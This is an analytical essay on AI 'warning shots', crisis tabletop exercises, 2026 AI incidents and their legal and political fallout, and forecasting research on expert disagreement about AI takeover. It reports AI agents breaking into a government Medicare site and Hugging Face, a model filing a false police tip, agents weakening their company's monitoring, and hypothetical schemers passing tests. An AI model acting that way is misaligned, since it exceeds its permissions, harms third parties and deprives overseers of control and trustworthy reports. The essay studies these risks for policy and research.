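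Researchers who expect people to patch over the warnings assume that AI will fail often and that, for a while, developers will be able to fix each failure. The essayist Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" behind many industrial accidents. After a plane crash, investigators usually find many earlier signs of trouble that people had got used to because nothing bad happened right away. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are especially prone to this because developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, traced the probable cause of the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew to a worn wire near a leaky coolant pipe.

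A warning can lead to a halt only if a dangerous system fails visibly while people can still control it. Barak expects AI that seeks power to show such warning signs, though he accepts that people might explain them away. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians already had a ban ready. They cite the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

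The panic forecast assumes the least about AI, because AI only has to look powerful enough for governments to fear a rival that has it. Panic could also speed up AI development. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they must build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore objects to AI safety advocates who hope a small disaster will win people over. She calls the idea of easy support after a disaster a fantasy, and points out that the advocates are trying to prevent disasters.

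### What a useful warning would look like

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that supports MIRI's call for a halt, lists what an event would need to produce effective action. The event would have to be likely to happen, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone would need to have a workable policy ready.

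A pandemic created with AI would shock people, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and a virus may carry no trace of the software used to design it. People would also want to use AI to fight the disease, so they might support faster AI development.

Cyberattacks on essential services are easier to link to AI. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol, although the attackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. Public attention seems to depend more on how much an attack disrupts everyday life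 than on its technical skill. However, each attack makes the next one less surprising, and governments tend to respond by buying more AI for defence.

The post concludes that there may never be a warning that works, so people should act now. It sets a high standard, counting a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence. But it allows that several smaller warnings and imperfect laws might together make some difference, if there is enough time.

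Even very large disasters may not change many minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked people sceptical of AI risk to imagine escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

### Where a response can fail

A successful response has four steps. Somebody has to detect that something is wrong and identify the cause. Then the people with the power to act have to agree on what to do, and do it in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Perfect detection would raise this only to about 51%, because the other three steps could still fail.

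People won't notice the danger if the AI hides well or nobody reads the records. They will misidentify the attacker if the evidence points to a foreign government when an AI acted alone, or to an AI acting alone when a government was responsible. Agreeing to stop is hard when companies or countries that stop would fall behind those that carry on. Even with an agreement, the response will fail if nobody can switch off the right machines.

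### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that took people through most of these steps. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

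In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups tried to work out who or what was responsible, because the answer changed how they wanted to respond. If China had attacked, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

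The groups also could not tell whether more attacks were coming, which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down the dangerous ones without shutting down everything. They moved towards more aggressive measures because another attack was possible. But they found some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

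The second half was set a week later. The organisers told the groups that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The AI did not communicate, and the participants could not tell what its goals were. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

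All four groups now wanted to cooperate with China and wished the two governments had set up a private channel beforehand. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communication networks they would need. Some participants wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the response depended on.

Participants said the government would need to be able to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, perhaps with AI companies, where most of the experts work. They also wanted secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before any crisis. Smith and colleagues treat these as possible areas for investment and will not judge which policies are best until they have run more exercises. Many participants thought that by the second half of the exercise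 an effective response might be nearly impossible, so the week spent looking for the culprit may have been decisive. If the number of machines the agents controlled doubled every day, it would be 128 times as large after that week.

The exercise made the government's task easier in one way, because the organisers revealed the true culprit after a week, while a real government might never be sure who was responsible. The AI also attacked openly, so the exercise did not test whether people would detect an AI that waited.

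Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found similar problems among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer told them. International negotiations were also too slow to help. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an American exercise in April 2025 about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant told the institute afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this.

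### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, an older series of games, covers the years before a crisis. Teams play governments and technology companies, mostly American and Chinese, racing to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) collected the lessons of 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours to play.

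In the games, governments were usually slow to act, and they reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, for instance by taking over its country's AI companies or forming a partnership with them. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

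These are the impressions of three people who ran the games, gathered in structured interviews. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players in a game about an AI race will probably race. Still, the games show how people who understand a danger can make it worse because each fears what the others will do.

### How long detection took in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of these forecasts, because people had to notice what had happened, tell one another about it and decide what to do. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and none of the AI systems involved is known to have wanted power.

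In June, an OpenAI agent researching Australian spending on medicines hacked into a government website with Medicare statistics. The data were not very sensitive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach on June 19 until OpenAI's security team recorded it | Up to 54 days |
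| From that record until OpenAI emailed the Australian agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security team saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent the email, which went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI told the government that it had needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's own security agencies had not detected the breach, and the government said an inquiry would look into why, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

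A smaller case at Anthropic followed the same pattern. In July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

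Companies found more incidents once they began to search their records. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic disclosed days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in that its own models had hacked into three organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

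A delay of three months did little harm here, because the agent had finished its task and left. An AI that was spreading or preparing an attack could do a great deal in that time. It was also unusually easy to tell who was responsible, because the companies had transcripts of their agents' actions. Nobody would have such records for an agent running on stolen computers. In November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The government treated it as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

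### The legal and political reaction

It is no longer fair to describe humanity's response to AI's warning signs as a collective shrug, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in August 2025.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. California wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, the Associated Press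 reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents". Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe".

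Both cases treat the incidents as ordinary corporate failures. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, compared AI to cars and toys, and blamed OpenAI's internal culture for an event that others had described as science fiction come true. That approach could make companies test their models more carefully and report problems sooner, but it does not limit how capable those models may become. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted something like this in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, arguing that accidents with weaker AI might not lead people to act against superintelligence.

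The White House chose voluntary measures. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord in which the companies promised strong internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. The same article cites a September poll in which three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. US intelligence agencies can examine the most advanced models before release, but this too is voluntary, according to the public affairs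 channel TVW.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Some of the strongest calls for restraint have come from the heads of companies in the AI race. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of Amodei, whose company is winning.

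Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). Companies that slow down together to avoid losing customers to one another may therefore be sued.

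On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for a law. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, and he wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If reaching superintelligence took five more generations of models, and each had to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day wait would add 70 days in total and a 90-day wait would add 450.

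Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam had the opposite complaint, that Amodei says nothing about how to prevent officials from abusing the power to stop AI.

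### Reacting without stopping?

AI companies kept releasing new models in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On November 18, two days after California sued OpenAI, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

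One can read the five months after the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that society is reacting. By the end of them, prosecutors and regulators were investigating, companies were disclosing incidents they might once have kept quiet, and a leading developer had postponed training a model. Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027, and California has passed rules for the independent auditors who examine AI products. The United States still had no binding national limit after five months, but laws normally take years, so this does not show that one will never come. The harm so far has also been small, so a stronger reaction might have been hard to justify.

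On the other reading, people react to the danger but keep developing AI. Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example leads other companies to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz grants that this sometimes works, but argues that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging its rivals to do the same. He considers even the best current practices far from adequate. If so, the lawsuits and delays are a version of the patching that Christiano described, in which people respond to each accident and carry on.

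The evidence so far fits the second reading somewhat better. Most of the measures concern how companies test models, report incidents or protect their computers. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest exception, but it is voluntary, and nothing yet prevents a competitor from using that time to catch up.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about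 this. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

An agreement would mean little without the United States, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

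Timing is a problem too. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. Amodei's forecast implies that misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet some time between March and September 2027. If he is right, the leaders will meet at least two months too late. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the summit, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

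## Why has debate not settled these questions?

Researchers have debated for years what an AI takeover would look like, but governments that want to prevent one still get conflicting advice. The researchers may not have understood one another. If so, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, arranged such a discussion.

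### An eight-week argument

The institute had already run a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's views much. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. The follow-up, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was partly a test of that suspicion.

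The study had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of this concerned group. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants made forecasts, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

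The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
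| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides ended slightly closer together, but the discussion accounts for little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

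Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the two sides disagree: they may not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they may expect different things to happen by 2030, they may expect different things in the longer run, or they may see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

### Do they understand each other?

The participants understood each other fairly well. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew the concerned participants considered alignment unsolved and thought past events were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology.

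The sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Six steps that are each 85% likely have a combined chance of only 0.85^6, or about 38%, so either side can make the other's outcome look unlikely by listing what it requires. The calculation doesn't show which outcome to treat as the default.

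Misunderstanding may once have been more common among people who agree that AI could win. Years before ChatGPT, the research group AI Impacts interviewed five relatively optimistic researchers, including Christiano, Shah and Gleave. Shah and Gleave said they understood other people's views much less well than they would have liked, and the optimists found MIRI's views particularly hard to understand.

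*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* attributes more of the disagreement to ignorance. For this 2025 paper, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from safety research and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. The experts fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

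About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. Respondents who knew safety concepts better tended to worry more. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

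Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of those invited to take the survey replied, and most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme.

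The survey included a small experiment that tested the explanation more directly. Each person read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, neither a short introduction to the arguments nor 80 hours of them persuaded many people.

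### Would events settle it by 2030?

If the two sides disagreed only about what will happen in the next few years, they could wait and see who was right. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study helped come up with about 250 events that might change their minds. For the most promising ones, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

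The best question found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of that would come from concerned participants lowering their risk estimates slightly if no group found such abilities. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if a group did find them, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

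Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A confident sceptic therefore has to expect that the answer to almost any question will leave their view unchanged.

Progress in AI's abilities turned out to be a poor test of the two sides' views. One proposed question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would slightly widen the typical disagreement. AI has since solved such problems, for example by refuting the geometry conjecture that Barak mentions. There was little reason to expect this to bring the two sides together, because they already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work by 2100.

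Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind, and that companies might not use powerful AI widely. They also disagreed with the concerned side about how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these disagreements will still be untested in 2030.

### What counts as evidence?

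The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas most sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from the subject rather than the people. Someone who predicts that the future will be like the past can point to the past, while someone who predicts a break with it has to explain why. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. If careful people with a good forecasting record hear such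 an argument and still won't raise their estimate from 0.1% to even 1%, that is evidence against it. But their record mostly covers questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

People with the same evidence can also give different probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen a star on one side, and three other sides may also have one. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the one you have seen, and 4/6 if you count every side that might have one. Two researchers might similarly put the risk from AI at 17% and 67% while agreeing on everything that is known. Comparing only those figures would make their disagreement look much larger than it is.

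### Disputes about causes

Some disagreements might be about words or values, and more evidence would not resolve those. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure this using the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. They had language models extract each guest's arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes and break them into statements of current fact, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and identified where the two groups contradicted each other.

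| Type of statement | Share of what guests said about existential risk | Share of the underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5% | about 4% |

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a disaster.

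The method covers only people whom one podcaster chose to invite, and it analyses what they said, which may differ from why they believe it. A model also had to guess many of the definitions and values, because guests often left them unstated. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had reservations about only four. This is good evidence that the extraction was accurate, but weaker evidence that the models found the right disagreements.

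The result is consistent with the eight-week study, whose participants had plenty of time to clear up definitions. Definitions may matter more among people who already accept the premise. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe by moving some of the probability to "takeover", which might leave people alive. But agreeing on a definition would not settle whether AI systems will wait before they attack.

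### Whose opinion counts?

Another question in the Forecasting Research Institute study was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned participants would find such a drop very reassuring, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would not change their view at all.

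The answer to this question would therefore probably push a typical pair further apart. One concerned participant put the risk at 30% and said it would fall to 15% if these researchers changed their minds, but gave only a 20% chance of that happening. To be consistent, the participant would have to raise the estimate to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic in the pair would stay near zero either way.

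Both sides expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That can be sensible, since a colleague whose judgement you trust may have seen something new. But it also means a group can keep a view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs. One participant in the earlier tournament had spent so much time on LessWrong that they had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype.

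People who share a conclusion also have a reason not to argue about how they reached it. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some safety advocates are tempted to welcome the book because it draws attention to AI risk. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended it to general readers while disagreeing with parts of it. The reviewer objected that even mildly different takeover stories call for substantially different research and policies.

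### What carries over to people who already worry

The eight-week study compared sceptics with the concerned, so most of its figures do not describe disputes such as the one between Barak and Yudkowsky. The researchers didn't ask the concerned participants which takeover scenario they expected, and they list that as a question for later work. But the concerned participants' forecasts still ranged widely at the end, from 2.4% to 55%.

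They also drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical events. If METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, some would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because somebody had caught it in time. They split six to five over whether annual economic growth above 15% would be good or bad news. Those who called it good news thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, while the others thought it would show that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

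Of the reasons the debate with sceptics stayed unsettled, the tendency to read the same evidence differently probably applies best to disputes among people who fear a takeover. Two such people can watch the same event and each become more confident in a different scenario, as happened when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring. The sceptics' demand for demonstrations applies only partly. Barak also wants to see signs of scheming in actual models, but he accepts much more of the theory than the sceptics did.

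Structured debate can still be useful. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether researchers in various fields who had worked with their opponents thought anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because both sides had refined their theories. But unlike most scientific opponents, researchers who disagree about an AI takeover cannot run an experiment on it together.

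### Scenarios that look alike until late

Several of the takeover scenarios predict that, for years, AI will get better, companies will use more of it, and most systems will be helpful most of the time. A patient schemer, a reward-seeker that people score generously and an honest assistant could all behave well in an ordinary test.

Suppose a schemer would pass a certain test 95% of the time and an honest system 99% of the time. For someone who thinks the two equally likely, a pass should lower the probability of a schemer only from 50% to about 49%. Further passes would provide more evidence if they were independent, but a schemer that can recognise one such test can probably recognise the next. A failure would be much more informative, though people would still argue about whether scheming or clumsiness caused it.

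Many researchers also don't have a complete scenario to compare with anyone else's. When asked why people had written so few concrete stories of how AI leads to catastrophe, Christiano guessed that it was partly because any detailed story is almost certainly wrong. Someone with the right expertise will spot a mistake, and others may use it to discredit the writer's whole position. Such stories also take a long time to write, and people who expect very fast progress may feel there is little left to say.

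Christiano also thought it was unclear how much good a story would do, and said most researchers were more excited about some specific way of helping. This surprised the questioner, who had assumed that people decide what could go wrong before choosing their research. Christiano replied that most people do have expectations about particular points, such as how explicitly an AI will represent its preferences, but haven't combined them into a story. Someone who works this way can be right about the part they study and never find out that a colleague's work assumes a different future.

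### Many arguments for one conclusion

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer. Erdil finds it suspicious that safety researchers have so many different arguments for expecting disaster and keep finding new ones, because this may mean they settled on the conclusion first. He points out that economists who oppose tariffs mostly give the same few reasons.

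Defenders of these researchers can reply that economists have a lot of data on tariffs, whereas nobody has data on superintelligence. A conclusion supported by several arguments is also harder to overturn. If four mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 5% chance, the total is 20%, and refuting one still leaves 15%.

The same sum suggests a way to tell robust reasoning from motivated reasoning. When someone gives up a scenario, their total should usually fall. If it stays at 20% because they have raised their estimates for the other scenarios enough to make up the difference, they should be able to say what they learned about those scenarios. If they can't, Erdil has good reason to be suspicious.

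### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

The founders of Mechanize also make a more serious charge, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should also predict something about existing systems. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour tells us little, because developers trained the models to produce it. Barnett and his co-founders compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

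They also reject the sharp line between a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. They expect a long period in which AI, like Microsoft today, is too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world, and in which people can find and fix problems. Developers have already made language models much more obedient by releasing them and correcting what went wrong.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so none would gain anything by trying. Carlsmith's reasoning also implies that an AI with almost no chance of success should usually behave well, whatever its goals. S.K. adds that gradual correction can fail without anyone noticing, as in *AI 2027*, where developers improve one model after another and still end up with the misaligned Agent-4.

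A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand for empirical evidence, because a theoretical argument can also be a good reason to believe something. That is true, but the best theoretical predictions usually rest on a theory that people have tested elsewhere. Physicists were confident an atomic bomb would work before anyone had exploded one, but they had already measured nuclear fission in the laboratory.

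The charge weakens the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence more than the case for their concern. If today's friendly behaviour would look the same whether or not AI is dangerous, it can't refute their theory, but it can't justify near-certainty of disaster either. The optimistic theory is also hard to test. Correcting mistakes as they appear works until the first mistake that nobody can correct, and both theories predict successful corrections until then.

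The Hugging Face break-in, eight months after the essay, gave both sides evidence. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as AI that cheats to get a better score, and the agents were doing roughly that. But the essay had also cited years of improvement in how well developers control their models, and OpenAI's agents then carried out an attack that nobody had asked for.

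## How does the disagreement hold up planning?

Some precautions make one disaster less likely but another more likely, so their value depends on which disaster is coming. People who expect different takeover scenarios may therefore disagree about whether to take them. They could still agree on what to do if every precaution helped against all the scenarios, or at least did no harm.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes one of the main conflicts as control against distribution. Some risks, such as terrorists using AI, favor control, which means giving fewer people access to the best models, publishing less research, and limiting models that anyone can download. The risk that a small group will seize power favors distribution, which means spreading AI widely and making governments and companies reveal how they use it. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well.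 He accepts narrow restrictions that address a measurable risk, but distrusts anything that reduces competition between AI companies or reserves the best AI for a chosen few.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* made this argument in 2023, before today's models existed. It warned that rules that centralise power in the name of safety are themselves dangerous, because large differences in power have often ended in violence and the subjection of whole societies.

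### The same risk, opposite advice

Suppose two researchers each put the total risk of a takeover at 20%. Researcher A thinks an AI would probably take over, and researcher B thinks a human probably would. A government proposes to restrict the best models to a few approved users. Both researchers expect this to halve the risk of AI takeover, because fewer people could steal a model or use it carelessly. They also expect it to raise the risk of human takeover by half, because the approved users would have AI that nobody else could match.

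| | AI takeover | Human takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the restriction | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| A, with the restriction | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| B, without the restriction | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| B, with the restriction | 2% | 24% | 26% |

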